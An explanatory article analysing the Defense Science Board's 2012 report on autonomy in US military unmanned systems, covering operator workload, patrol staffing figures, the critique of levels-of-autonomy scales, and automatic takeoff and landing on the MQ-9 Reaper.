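# Operator Workload and Human-Machine Teamwork in the Defense Science Board's 2012 Report on Autonomy

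## What did the 2012 report say about people and unmanned systems?

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) examines how the US Department of Defense (DoD) uses, and should use, machines that carry out part of a mission on their own. It focuses mainly on unmanned systems, which are vehicles with no one aboard that people control or supervise from elsewhere. The MQ-1 Predator aircraft is the best-known example, but the term also covers bomb-disposal robots, boats and submersibles. The study repeatedly makes two claims about people. The first is that unmanned systems needed large staffs, often about 170 people to keep a single patrol of aircraft over an area around the clock. The second is that autonomy is most useful when it extends what people can do and reduces their mental load, and much less useful when it simply replaces them.

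### The request and the task force

The Board is a federal advisory committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, usually through temporary task forces of outside experts. Its conclusions do not bind the Defense Department. According to Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, a note on a later Board study of autonomy, the Board has advised on military science and technology since the late 1950s.

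Ashton Carter, then Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics and the department's chief weapons buyer, requested the 2012 study in a memorandum of 29 March 2010. He wrote enthusiastically of "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" and wanted a roadmap for reaching that potential quickly. The terms of reference told the task force to review the technology and the services' plans for it, look for missed opportunities and barriers, and consider what an adversary might do with the same machines. The task force was also to assess the effects on training and force structure, including chances to shrink the "forward footprint", the equipment and personnel that US forces station in or near a war zone. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a June briefing by the task force's two chairs, restated this item as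 a focus on reducing weapon system cost and the number of personnel deployed forward. Carter did not ask how demanding the operators' work was, and the task force raised that issue itself.

Its membership helps explain why. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, works on robots for disaster relief and used that field to illustrate the study's concepts when she later briefed others on it. She and J. L. Burke had published a chapter in 2010 on how many people it takes to operate a robot safely. James Shields came from the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which develops planning software for autonomous vehicles. David Woods of Ohio State University, a member of the task force, studies people and machines as a single unit that does mental work. He and Nadine Sarter had written a series of papers on operators surprised by what their automation did.

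Several of the study's arguments about operators cite Murphy's or Woods's own earlier research, so they are the considered views that these specialists had held for years, not new findings from a neutral panel. The other members were artificial intelligence researchers, retired generals and an admiral, and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. Those companies stood to gain from advice to buy more autonomy but had nothing obvious to gain from criticism of existing designs, which gives that criticism some extra weight.

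The task force finished gathering information in October 2011. Murphy and Shields signed their covering letter on 11 June 2012, and the Board forwarded the final report on 19 July. The report therefore describes the forces as they were about nine months before the date on its cover, when US troops were still fighting in Afghanistan.

### Autonomy as delegation

The Defense Science Board task force thought that people's worry about the word "autonomy" was holding the technology back. It defined autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. Under its working rule, any function that people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous, whether the software is flying an aircraft from one map point to the next, drawing up a plan, checking an engine for faults or sorting through images. The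 term applies to individual functions, so an aircraft can hold its course autonomously while a person decides where its camera points.

Designers set the boundaries within which an autonomous system acts. The task force drew on the principle of bounded rationality from Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, which holds that a program can act only on the information it has, in the computing time available, within the limits of its algorithms. The task force also claimed that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level, and argued that no machine is completely autonomous, any more than a soldier is.

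"At some level" can include very loose supervision, however. In its chapter on technology, the task force described "taskable agents", vehicles that receive a whole mission and carry it out alone while the human attends to something else. On covert surveillance, such a vehicle might work for days or weeks before it returned. Its supervisor has briefed it and sent it out, but nobody is watching it. A bounded system can also be unpredictable. The task force conceded, in its chapter on testing, that autonomy software responds to its surroundings in ways that testers cannot fully forecast. The claim holds up well on who sets the limits and who answers for the result, but less well on who has control at a given moment.

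### Cognitive workload and human-systems integration

Supervising a machine can be hard work even when it involves little visible activity. *Cognitive workload* is how much attention, memory and judgment a task requires, regardless of how long it takes. Ten minutes of steering a vehicle over a delayed video link can involve a much heavier workload than a long shift of easier work.

The Defense Science Board task force described operator workload mostly through examples. Two soldiers often operated one small unmanned aircraft, with one flying it while the other watched raw video, possibly for hours. Control units tended to put all their information on a screen, which overloaded the operator's eyes and made no use of the other senses. Ground-robot operators sometimes needed a second robot to see where the first one's arm was relative to the object it was reaching for. A computer could take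 on some of this work by avoiding obstacles faster than a person working through a network lag, watching the diagnostic displays, or flagging the parts of a video worth viewing. But the task force noted that better navigation software might make piloting easier and still not be enough to reduce the number of people needed.

Engineers use the term *human-systems integration* for designing a system together with its operators, staffing, training and working conditions. The task force mostly wrote of "human-system collaboration" instead, a narrower idea about how operator and computer share cognitive work during a mission. It argued that, for the operator, autonomy is this collaboration, and that designers often overlook it. The report also discussed staffing and training at length, chiefly in the chapter on how the services bought unmanned systems and sent them to war.

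### Demonstrators in a war zone

According to the Defense Science Board, the unmanned aircraft in use had begun as demonstrators, built to show that a remotely operated aircraft could collect intelligence for longer than a crewed one and in finer detail than a satellite. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then created an urgent demand for them, because commanders wanted constant surveillance of individuals they were hunting and of roads where insurgents planted bombs. Prototypes went to the war zones before the services had settled how many people should staff them, how to train those people, or how forces would use the systems in the field (the concept of operations). Spare parts were often unavailable, and the networks could not carry all the data the vehicles collected. No unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field, and units often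 first learned to use their equipment in combat.

The military put the Predator to uses its designers had not foreseen. The services armed it so that the aircraft that found a target could also strike it. Ground units began to receive video directly from the aircraft overhead. Crews watched insurgents bury a bomb and then followed them, hoping to find the bomb-maker. The task force admired this ingenuity but also saw it as one reason for the large staffs. The systems were often brittle, meaning they tended to fail in conditions their designers had not planned for, and the traditional response was to add people to work around the limits. Nobody had given much thought to which mental tasks a computer might take over from the crew, because the demonstration systems were meant to show that remote operation worked.

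The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three months for the same position. Neither had a high-fidelity simulator for pilots and sensor operators.

The task force noted that other advanced weapons had run into similar trouble when the services rushed them into combat. But it also found that the lack of preparation persisted through both wars, so a hurried start seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. In forwarding the report, the Board's chairman named poor design and badly coordinated research as obstacles alongside urgent deployment. The department's buying process added to the problem, since its milestones tracked the vehicle's hardware and contractors often treated the autonomy software as something to add later. The task force's account is informed testimony from briefings and site visits. It cannot separate the effect of haste from the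 effect of bad design, because no system had gone through the full test process before deployment to provide a comparison.

### The recommendations

Most of the task force's recommendations affect operators somewhere, though only some of them are about operators. The table groups the main ones.

| Recommendation | Who should act | Bearing on operators |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon "levels of autonomy" and adopt a reference framework for design | The whole department | Direct: designers must state which mental tasks fall to the person and which to the computer |
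| Coordinate research across the services | The research and engineering chief, with the services | Direct: priorities include natural user interfaces and trusted human-system collaboration |
| Develop test methods suited to autonomy | The under secretary for acquisition | Direct: testers would measure the user's trust and check how the system interacts with its supervisor |
| Put lessons from the wars into education, war games and training | The services | Direct: operators would get a common channel for reporting problems, and training that builds trust |
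| Feed field experience into requirements for new systems | The Joint Staff and the services | Direct: what crews learned in combat would shape the next design |
| Buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, under government ownership | The services | Indirect: upgrades could cut staffing, and one control station could serve several vehicle types |
| Recruit and keep artificial intelligence and software engineers | The department and the services | None directly |
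| Track adversaries' unmanned systems and rehearse against them | The Defense Intelligence Agency, other intelligence agencies and the services | None directly |

The advice on software ownership went against the interests of the contractors, whose proprietary code forced the government to return to them for every enhancement. Under training, the Defense Science Board task force also asked the services to "validate projected manning efficiencies", meaning to check during training whether the promised reductions in staffing were real. This was a brief item in a long list, but it shows that the task force wanted evidence of these reductions even though it expected autonomy to produce them.

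According to slides on the National Defense Industrial Association's website, the report's research priorities drove the technology areas that the Pentagon's own autonomy group had adopted by 2015.

### Reception in 2012

The department released the report at the end of August 2012. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists covered it on 6 September in Secrecy News' *Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), presenting it first as a call for more autonomy. He added that the Board was not proposing to build Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, "at this time", and he included the point about human supervision and the warning that existing designs were brittle. The trade press took a similar line. Inside Defense reported on the underused technology and the proposed research program. Erwin, in *Expert advice to Pentagon*, a column on technology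 trends, wrote that timidity and misconceptions about robots were hindering progress.

Other coverage focused on distrust. Spencer Ackerman of Wired's Danger Room blog wrote that people who work with military robots often imagine that autonomy means doing a human's job, when it means helping a human do the job better. He also wrote that some of them do not believe the machines work as directed. *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (Goldsmith, 2012), a post on the national security law site Lawfare, recommended Ackerman's article and reproduced much of it. Smithsonian magazine's *Don’t Trust Robots?* went further and said the study revealed that many people who deal with robots every day are wary of them.

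The Defense Science Board task force's complaint was about what operators had been given to work with. In their covering letter, Murphy and Shields did write of a lack of trust among operators. In the body of the report, however, "lack of trust" is a collective label for several problems that commanders and operators faced, including complex software and poor design, and the task force did not present it as a survey result. The task force attributed the fantasy of machines making uncontrolled decisions to the press and some military leaders, and said nothing similar about crews. Readers of the popular coverage could easily have concluded that the operators' attitude was the obstacle, which is more than the task force had established.

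Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, a post on the magazine's Battleland blog, covered staffing and did not discuss trust. It described as "a gem" in an otherwise heavy document the Air Force's statement that manning its unmanned aircraft was its most critical staffing problem. It also gave the Board's figures for how many people each patrol required.

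## Why did one unmanned patrol need about 170 people?

Most of the people behind an unmanned patrol maintained the aircraft or analyzed the data they collected. Each combat air patrol, or orbit, generally took three aircraft near the war zone plus a fourth at home for training. The Defense Science Board task force published a staffing chart for two Air Force aircraft, the Predator and the larger, higher-flying RQ-4 Global Hawk, and Time magazine reported its figures. A Predator patrol took 76 people for maintenance and 52 for exploitation, which means turning raw video and other sensor data into usable intelligence. A Global Hawk patrol took 108 and 96. Pilots and sensor operators, who point the cameras, made up less than 15% of the staff.

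If the Predator total was 170, about 45% of those people worked in maintenance and about 31% in exploitation. At most 25 flew the aircraft or worked its sensors, which leaves at least 17 in jobs that Time did not list.

The chart did not cover the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* reported that a patrol by either aircraft needed about 170 people. In the same article, Air Force spokesman Maj. Richard Johnson put the total for a Global Hawk patrol at around 260, including some 160 imagery analysts. That leaves about 100 people for all other jobs, fewer than the 108 maintainers in the task force's chart, so the two counts must come from different dates or categorize people differently. Johnson warned against comparing the aircraft too closely, since a Global Hawk collects far more data.

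Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, later counted the people needed for a typical Predator or Reaper patrol by location. In CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021), he listed 49 at the control site in the United States and 59 at the overseas airfield, but left out exploitation. Adding the task force's 52 people for exploitation gives 160, close enough to 170 to suggest that both counts describe much the same organization.

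| Patrol and source of the count | Maintenance | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, task force | 76 | 52 | About 170 |
| Global Hawk, task force | 108 | 96 | More than 204 |
| Global Hawk, Air Force spokesman | Not separated | About 160 | About 260 |
| Predator or Reaper, Harrison | More than half of the total | Left out | 108 |

Harrison also explained the size of the flight crew. The Air Force wanted at least one pilot and one sensor operator controlling each aircraft at all times. A flight could last 16 hours or more and crews had to rest, so each patrol needed 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators in the United States. Satellite links delayed the signal by about half a second, which was too long for landing by hand, so another three pilots and three sensor operators worked from the overseas airfield.

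### From 20 patrols to 85

The task force attributed the staffing to a mismatch between how the aircraft were designed and how they were used. Planners had expected about 20 orbits to watch an area and find targets. Commanders later wanted 85, around the clock, with sensor coverage connected across a whole region. The task force said this demand exceeded the designed capacity and often resulted in patrols that needed 170 people. It also blamed unplanned uses and brittle designs.

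Growth in the number of patrols better explains the large total staff than the large staff for each patrol. At 170 people each, 20 patrols would need 3,400 people and 85 would need 14,450. Some of the 170 were needed to cover 24 hours in shifts. The task force gave no staffing count for a Predator flown as its designers had intended, so we can't tell from its report how many of the 170 were there to work around the machine's limits.

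The task force's figure of 85 patrols was probably a surge capacity that it mistook for everyday demand. In an appendix, the task force wrote that the Air Force was flying some 57 patrols and hoped to reach 65 by 2013, and it described the 65 as an objective, not a firm requirement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Retooling the Reaper Regime* reported that the fiscal 2013 budget request paid for 65 patrols and allowed a surge to 85 if necessary, and Air Force testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee (2014) gave the same two numbers.

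The expected 20 likely comes from the Defense Department's goal of 21 Predator patrols by 2010, according to DVIDS's *Predator Combat Air Patrols Double in One Year* (2008), a news item from the military's media service. The Air Force started its 24th patrol on 1 May 2008, giving it twice as many as a year earlier. It reported reaching 60 on 15 September 2011, 40 with Predators and 20 with Reapers.

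Patrol counts for the early years are inconsistent. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Army Unmanned Aircraft Vehicle and Air Force* (2016), General Herbert Carlisle, then head of Air Combat Command, gave figures of seven patrols for 2007 and 65 for 2015. He called this more than a fivefold increase, although by his figures it was more than ninefold. By any of these counts, the fleet grew several times over within a few years.

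By 2012 the Air Force was limited more by people than by aircraft. It had planned to buy 48 Reapers in fiscal 2013 but cut the order to 24 after a review found that undertrained crews and too little ground capacity were the "limiting factor". It moved money to crews, training and ground stations.

### Nineteen analysts, or 2,000

In the appendix on aircraft, the Defense Science Board task force wrote, without citing a source, that each orbit required 19 analysts for exploitation, the work of interpreting what the sensors collect. It expected new wide-area sensors to raise that number to as many as 2,000.

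Both numbers almost certainly come from General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In November, The Washington Times (2010) reported that he had told an intelligence conference he needed 19 analysts to process the video from one Predator, and would need 2,000 if the aircraft carried next-generation sensors. He was explaining why he could not solve the problem by hiring more analysts.

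Cartwright's estimate of 2,000 analysts seems to assume that staff grow in step with the number of things watched. Older aircraft produced one video stream per patrol. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Reaper Harvest*, an aircraft with Gorgon Stare, a wide-area sensor, would produce 10. Ten streams with 19 analysts each would require only 190 people, but Cartwright spoke of following "scores of targets" with one sensor, and 2,000 analysts in groups of 19 could follow about 105. The first version of Gorgon Stare could view a square four kilometers on a side, which Lt. Gen. Larry James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, compared in Air & Space Forces Magazine to a village or small town. Such an area could conceivably contain a hundred targets, but it is unclear whether anyone would want a full team on each. The 2,000 figure is best read as a warning about what would happen if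 working methods stayed the same.

Cartwright's figure of 19 analysts for a Predator patrol does not contradict the task force's figure of 52 exploitation staff. Cartwright was counting analysts who processed video feeds. The task force's chart covered everyone in exploitation, and Time described their material as video and other information, so the larger number could include people who handled other data or supported the analysts. Shifts could also explain the difference, since 52 is a little under three times 19. Neither source defines its number precisely enough to show which explanation is right.

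Two more of the task force's figures have no stated source, and nothing published by others indicates where they came from. The task force wrote that the growth in Predator data had led to a 30% increase in the number of analysts, and that only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It did not give the starting number or the period for the 30%. The 5% could reflect sensible filtering as easily as a failure to deliver, because much surveillance video shows nothing happening, and commanders and intelligence staffs used the data too. The task force did not estimate how much of the data soldiers needed, which would have made the figure more meaningful.

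The general claim that collection was growing faster than analysis has better support. The task force noted that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery for the US government, held more than 25 million minutes of full-motion video, or about 47 years of viewing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* included a chart showing that the number of individual camera views was rising faster than the number of patrols. It also reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often works for the military, had urged the Air Force to enlarge its exploitation force.

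In Air & Space Forces Magazine, James said the Air Force had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need more than 100,000 by about 2015. On another occasion, which the magazine also reported, he attributed the projection to a RAND study and gave the date as 2016. Both times he said the Air Force could not supply that many. Smithsonian magazine's *The Intel Net* also gives a staff of some 6,000, spread over 27 sites. The projection was an estimate of future workload, and the Air Force never planned to hire enough analysts to match it.

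### Project Maven: fewer analysts or more output?

The task force expected two different benefits from automating exploitation. In its technology chapter, it expected software that recognized objects, or merely directed analysts to the interesting parts of a video, to reduce the number of analysts. In its chapter on acquisition, it expected the software to let the existing analysts handle more.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known attempt to automate some of the analysts' work, aimed mainly to increase their output. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, established it in an April 2017 memorandum. Its first task was to automate or assist the analysis of video from unmanned aircraft in the campaign against the Islamic State, using software that picked out objects such as vehicles and people. Col. Drew Cukor, who led the team, said that year that he hoped one analyst would eventually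 do two or three times as much work.

Maven later became a much broader system that combines many kinds of intelligence for commanders choosing targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises, where about 20 people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison concerns targeting staff, not the analysts assigned to an aircraft. Harrison's 2021 brief still treated savings in exploitation staff as something machine learning might deliver, and referred readers to other studies. This evidence supports a rise in output, but it does not establish that Maven or its successors reduced the 52 exploitation jobs on a Predator patrol, because none of it compares a patrol's staffing before and after the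 software arrived.

### Was the workforce hidden?

The Air Force spoke publicly about the number of people its unmanned aircraft required. *Contractors, UAVs, and the future of war* (UASIT, 2012), a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes part of a McClatchy news story in which General Philip Breedlove, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said, "Our No. 1 manning problem in the Air Force is manning our unmanned platforms." This is probably the statement that the task force later repeated without naming anyone. The same story gave figures of 168 people for a Predator, 300 for a Global Hawk and fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter, but the Predator figure covered 24 hours in the air and the F-16 figure covered a single mission.

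Before the task force reported, *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) had argued that systems designed to reduce the need for human operators require more people to support them. Its main example was the unmanned aircraft, which needs shifts of operators, maintainers and analysts. The article also cited a rule that Robin Murphy, later co-chair of the task force, had drawn from search-and-rescue robots. Under this rule, a robot in the field will fall short of its intended autonomy, and the shortfall makes coordination with people harder.

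The Predator is an awkward example of this paradox because it had little autonomy. The article itself noted that human handlers still controlled the vast majority of military robots. A patrol's staffing therefore shows that taking the pilot out of the aircraft does not remove the work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a more autonomous aircraft would need more or fewer people.

Crewed aircraft need maintainers too, so comparing unmanned aircraft with them is a harder test. In 2018 Lt. Gen. Steven Kwast, who headed the Air Force's training command, said that it took 10 people to fly one unmanned aircraft, while a manned squadron operated at 1.5 to 1, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*. "We have to change that, because it's too expensive in manpower," he said. Pawlyk (2018), in *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning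 for Its UAVs*, quoted him on the need to project power more cheaply than an adversary.

Kwast's 10 looks like Harrison's crew ratio of 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators for a continuous patrol. A patrol has four aircraft, so the ratio is about 2.5 crews per aircraft, much closer to the 1.5 for fighters. Fighters also spend most of their time on the ground. Kwast cited a fall from 13 people for the first Predators to 10 as progress, but Harrison, writing three years later, still counted 13 when he included the crews who handled takeoff and landing. Some of the improvement may come from a difference in what people counted.

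Harrison compared personnel costs per flying hour, rather than numbers of people, and reached a more favorable result. Using Air Force cost records for 2010 to 2017, he found that these costs were lower for remotely piloted aircraft than for crewed surveillance aircraft, mainly because the remotely piloted aircraft flew more. A Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year at its peak and a Predator more than 1,300, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew between 400 and 800. Personnel costs stay largely fixed however much an aircraft flies, so each extra hour lowers the hourly average. Per aircraft, a Predator's personnel cost about as much as an F-16's.

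General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, helped to pay for Harrison's study. His decision to leave out exploitation, the analysis of sensor data, favors unmanned aircraft. He argued that a crewed aircraft flying the same sensors for the same hours would produce the same data and need the same analysts. That is fair as a comparison between airframes, but few crewed aircraft could have flown those hours, and Harrison acknowledged that round-the-clock surveillance created further demand for intelligence. His personnel costs covered military and civilian employees, so they seem to omit contractors, without whom drone operations would have stopped, according to McClatchy. The word "hidden" is reasonable for the analysts and contractors left out of the accounts, though it describes the workforce as a whole poorly.

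The Air Force did not shrink its force when unmanned aircraft made flight hours cheaper. It added the new crews to the ones it already had, and commanders used the new aircraft to meet demand that nobody could meet before. By 2017 Predators and Reapers were flying 385,000 hours a year, roughly six times as many as all crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The U-2, a crewed spy plane whose work overlaps with the Global Hawk's, kept flying its usual 16,000 to 17,000 hours while the Global Hawk fleet passed 32,000.

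### The shortage of crews

That demand fell hardest on the pilots, a small share of the workforce. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, in early 2015, Air Force leaders said pilots of remotely piloted aircraft were flying 900 to 1,100 hours a year, compared with 200 to 300 for pilots of manned aircraft. The remote pilots worked six days in a row, for 13 or 14 hours a day. Their flying hours are consistent with Harrison's ratio of ten crews per patrol. A year has 8,760 hours, so ten crews sharing one continuous patrol would each fly about 876 hours. Pilots who flew 1,100 hours had the workload of a patrol with only eight crews.

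The Air Force was training 180 new pilots a year, needed 300 and was losing 240. Its training units had only 63% of their staff, partly because it kept assigning potential instructors to patrols. That autumn Ashton Carter, who had commissioned the task force's study and was by then Secretary of Defense, approved a cut from 65 patrols to 60 to free pilots for the training units. At the 2016 Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing, chairman Tom Cotton still called the force "undermanned, overworked, and demoralized".

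Hiring more pilots did little to reduce the Air Force's shortage because the number of funded positions also rose. According to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Air Force had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded positions in August 2015, a gap of 22%. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots, 45% more, but funded positions had risen to 1,652 and the gap was still 20%. Among sensor operators, the gap widened from less than 10% in fiscal 2016 to 28% in 2019.

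Some of the new positions were meant to relieve the crews. In January 2017 the Air Force approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy, under which a unit would either fly combat missions or train and recover, instead of doing both at once. The policy required a new wing and therefore more people, so a persistent gap in 2019 does not mean that conditions were as bad as in 2015. But the training system was still under strain. GAO found that the Air Force had based its instructor requirement on a 49-day course, although the course had grown to 83 days, and that it had temporarily shortened training to cope.

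The shortage has since eased. GAO reported in a 2024 update that the Air Force had put the combat-to-dwell policy into effect and had enough people to sustain it. GAO also closed its recommendation on tracking recruitment as no longer valid. Officials credited high retention and a reduced need for crews. They did not credit automation, and the task force had not expected the staffing problem to end this way.

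## What did designing for teamwork instead of replacement mean?

The Defense Science Board task force wanted automation to cut staffing, but it distrusted the usual way of estimating the savings. It warned against the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work. Giving a task to a computer changes what the remaining people do, who is responsible for the result and what everyone has to learn. Someone must set the machine up, watch it, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Planners who only subtract the hours of the old task leave out these changes and the new work.

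The task force blamed this kind of thinking for unexpected increases in staff. It also linked greater autonomy in weapons to new kinds of failure, including friendly-fire deaths, and cited a study of the Patriot air-defense missile.

The report did not always follow its own advice. Its technology chapter proposed replacing the two full-time operators of a small unmanned aircraft with "a single, part-time operator who is assigned multiple units". It said the software already existed and could run on a laptop. But it cited no trial in which one part-time operator had done the job and did not count the new work of supervising several aircraft.

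### The dispute over levels of autonomy

Levels-of-autonomy scales rank a system by how much it does without a human. Many derive from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1978 in a study of undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides, acts and ignores the human.

According to the Defense Science Board task force, Sheridan's levels were a way to describe how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment, but the services had turned them into a development plan. The services treated each level as a harder engineering goal than the last and assumed a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission.

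The task force objected that a mission has many functions running at once, and that people and machines share each one differently. An aircraft might follow its route without help while software marks possible targets in the video and a person decides whether to fire. No single level would describe this aircraft, because it would rank high on the scale for navigation, in the middle for searching and low for weapons. If the weather turned bad and the pilot took over the steering, its level for navigation would drop.

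The task force thought the mistake caused practical problems. When a program's milestones are computer functions, developers focus on them and neglect the displays that show operators what the vehicle is doing. Units then add people to fill the gaps. This is plausible, but the task force did not name any program that had gone wrong in this way when it made the argument.

The best-known experimental case for using levels of automation as a design tool comes from Mica Endsley, later the Air Force's chief scientist, and David Kaber. In a 1999 article in the journal *Ergonomics*, they split a control task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels by who performed each function, and tested volunteers on a simulation that included automation failures. In normal conditions, people performed best when the computer carried out the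 actions, but they then had more trouble recovering when the automation failed. Performance suffered when the person and the computer generated options together. A designer could use such results to decide which functions to automate.

In 2018, Endsley again defended levels of automation, in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, as one of several design choices that help predict human performance. She was replying to Kaber, who had come to question some of the assumptions behind such scales.

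The critics had meanwhile restated their case in a 2013 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which David Woods of the task force wrote with three others. "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" called it a myth that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.

Endsley and Kaber disagree with the task force less than it seems. They assigned functions within a task, which is close to what the task force wanted designers to do. The task force mainly objected to assigning a single level of autonomy to a whole vehicle. Its argument against that is strong, but it is weaker as a case for abandoning levels altogether. The task force itself cited a 1997 paper by Kaber and Endsley that recommended intermediate levels of automation, and its chapter on testing used the phrase "as the level of autonomy increases". Some term for the degree of autonomy therefore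 seems hard to avoid.

### Three views and five trade-offs

The Defense Science Board task force proposed replacing levels of autonomy with a reference framework in which designers would examine a system from three views. It called the framework a starting point for the Department of Defense to refine.

One view divides the work by type of user. Pilots and sensor operators control a vehicle, section leaders plan for several vehicles, and mission commanders allocate forces. For each group, designers list the mental tasks and state whether a person, a computer or both will do each one. The task force found that most autonomy served the vehicle's operators, while commanders' staffs often matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

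Another view considers the beginning, middle and end of a mission separately, because the best way to divide work between people and machines changes along the way. Developers had put most of their effort into the uneventful middle, such as following a planned route.

The last view covers five trade-offs across the whole system. Autonomy can improve one part of a system and damage another, even when the new function works as intended.

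| Trade-off | What designers must balance | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions and the ability to handle surprises | The system becomes brittle and fails when conditions change. |
| Plans | Efficient pursuit of a plan and thorough checks that it still makes sense | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits the situation. |
| Impact | Central control and action spread across several units | Coordination takes too many people and too much time. |
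| Perspectives | A detailed local view and a broad overall one | Operators receive too much data and decide slowly. |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | People and machines fail to coordinate, and each group shifts risk or blame to another. |

The task force seems to have swapped its written definitions of "impact" and "perspectives", but its own summary table matches the descriptions above.

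The framework helps designers ask good questions, but it gives them no way to score the answers. The task force wrote that balancing fitness required a formal measure of brittleness, but did not provide one. A program manager can put "level 6" in a contract much more easily than "a good balance between efficiency and thoroughness", which may help explain why levels of autonomy remained in use.

### Takeoff and landing as an example

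The Defense Science Board task force wrote that automating takeoff and landing could cut the cost of operating the Predator by 30%, but it gave no source. The figure looks high if it refers to crews alone, since the six people who handled takeoff and landing were under 6% of the staff in Todd Harrison's count. To reach 30%, most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as training, ground equipment or fewer crashes.

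The users' view shows that the change affects more than the pilot. The pilot stops flying by hand and starts supervising an autopilot. The squadron no longer needs a separate crew at the airfield, so the commander can send the aircraft to places without one.

Considering the whole mission draws attention to the handover between automatic and manual control, as well as to takeoff and landing. The handover needs its own design because the person taking over may have only seconds to understand the aircraft's condition.

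All five trade-offs apply:

- **Fitness:** an autopilot that lands precisely in tested winds may do badly in others.
- **Plans:** the aircraft must be able to abandon an approach if something blocks the runway.
- **Impact:** one distant crew can serve many airfields, but has to coordinate with the maintainers at each.
- **Perspectives:** that crew sees the runway through the aircraft's sensors and may miss what people on the spot would notice.
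- **Responsibility:** the crew can concentrate on the mission, provided everyone knows who must act if the landing goes wrong.

### Automatic landing on the MQ-9

In 2012 the task force listed automatic takeoff and landing among the proven technologies that the Pentagon underused. The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018 without testing the 30% estimate on it. The Block 5 version of its successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, first landed automatically on 7 August 2018 and first took off automatically two days later, according to ASDNews' *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018).

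Development testing ended in October 2020. It included heavy crosswinds and landings after the aircraft had lost its control link, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. An attack squadron at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada first used the system on a training flight on 3 August 2021. Bernard (2021), in *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*, called the extra training "significant" and listed hours of classes, a standardized test, a simulator session on emergencies and local flights.

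Specialists at the airfield had handled takeoff and landing, so most MQ-9 crews had never launched or landed a Reaper, as Munguia noted in *SLR*. The new system automated the flying that specialists had done by hand and gave these crews the job of supervising takeoffs and landings. This is a good example of what the task force meant by the substitution myth.

The system also allowed much smaller deployments. An MQ-9 operation had previously sent about 55 maintainers abroad along with its ground stations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite in ACE Push*. In exercises, 10 people and a pallet and a half of equipment were enough. Two technicians on one exercise had learned tasks that crew chiefs usually perform. The aircraft still needed a human crew to supervise it. A short exercise also demands less than a continuous patrol, so a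 patrol may not be able to cut its maintenance staff by four-fifths.

The Air Force used the people it freed to fly more missions. The 11th Attack Squadron had taught crews to take off and land by hand. It flew its last sorties for that training on 22 May 2025 and entered combat that October. "From a manpower perspective, we got a lot bigger," its director of operations said in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (O'Shea, 2026). The squadron now had to fly around the clock and teach its crews every phase of the mission. Demand for the MQ-9 was also rising, so the squadron's growth is weak evidence of how many people each flight needed.

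An accident in Africa shows how automation can create new ways to fail. On 11 February 2024 a pilot started an automatic takeoff, and the autopilot set the engine to full power. The checklist also required the pilot to move the throttle to 100%, but the pilot left it at idle. This made no difference until the pilot switched to manual control 21 seconds after takeoff. The throttle then controlled the engine, and the aircraft lost thrust.

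The pilot took another 22 seconds to begin adding power, and the Reaper hit the ground 44 seconds after takeoff. Investigators found in a simulator that a correct response within 18 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. The squadron's crews were used to switching the automation off early because of airspace limits at their home base.

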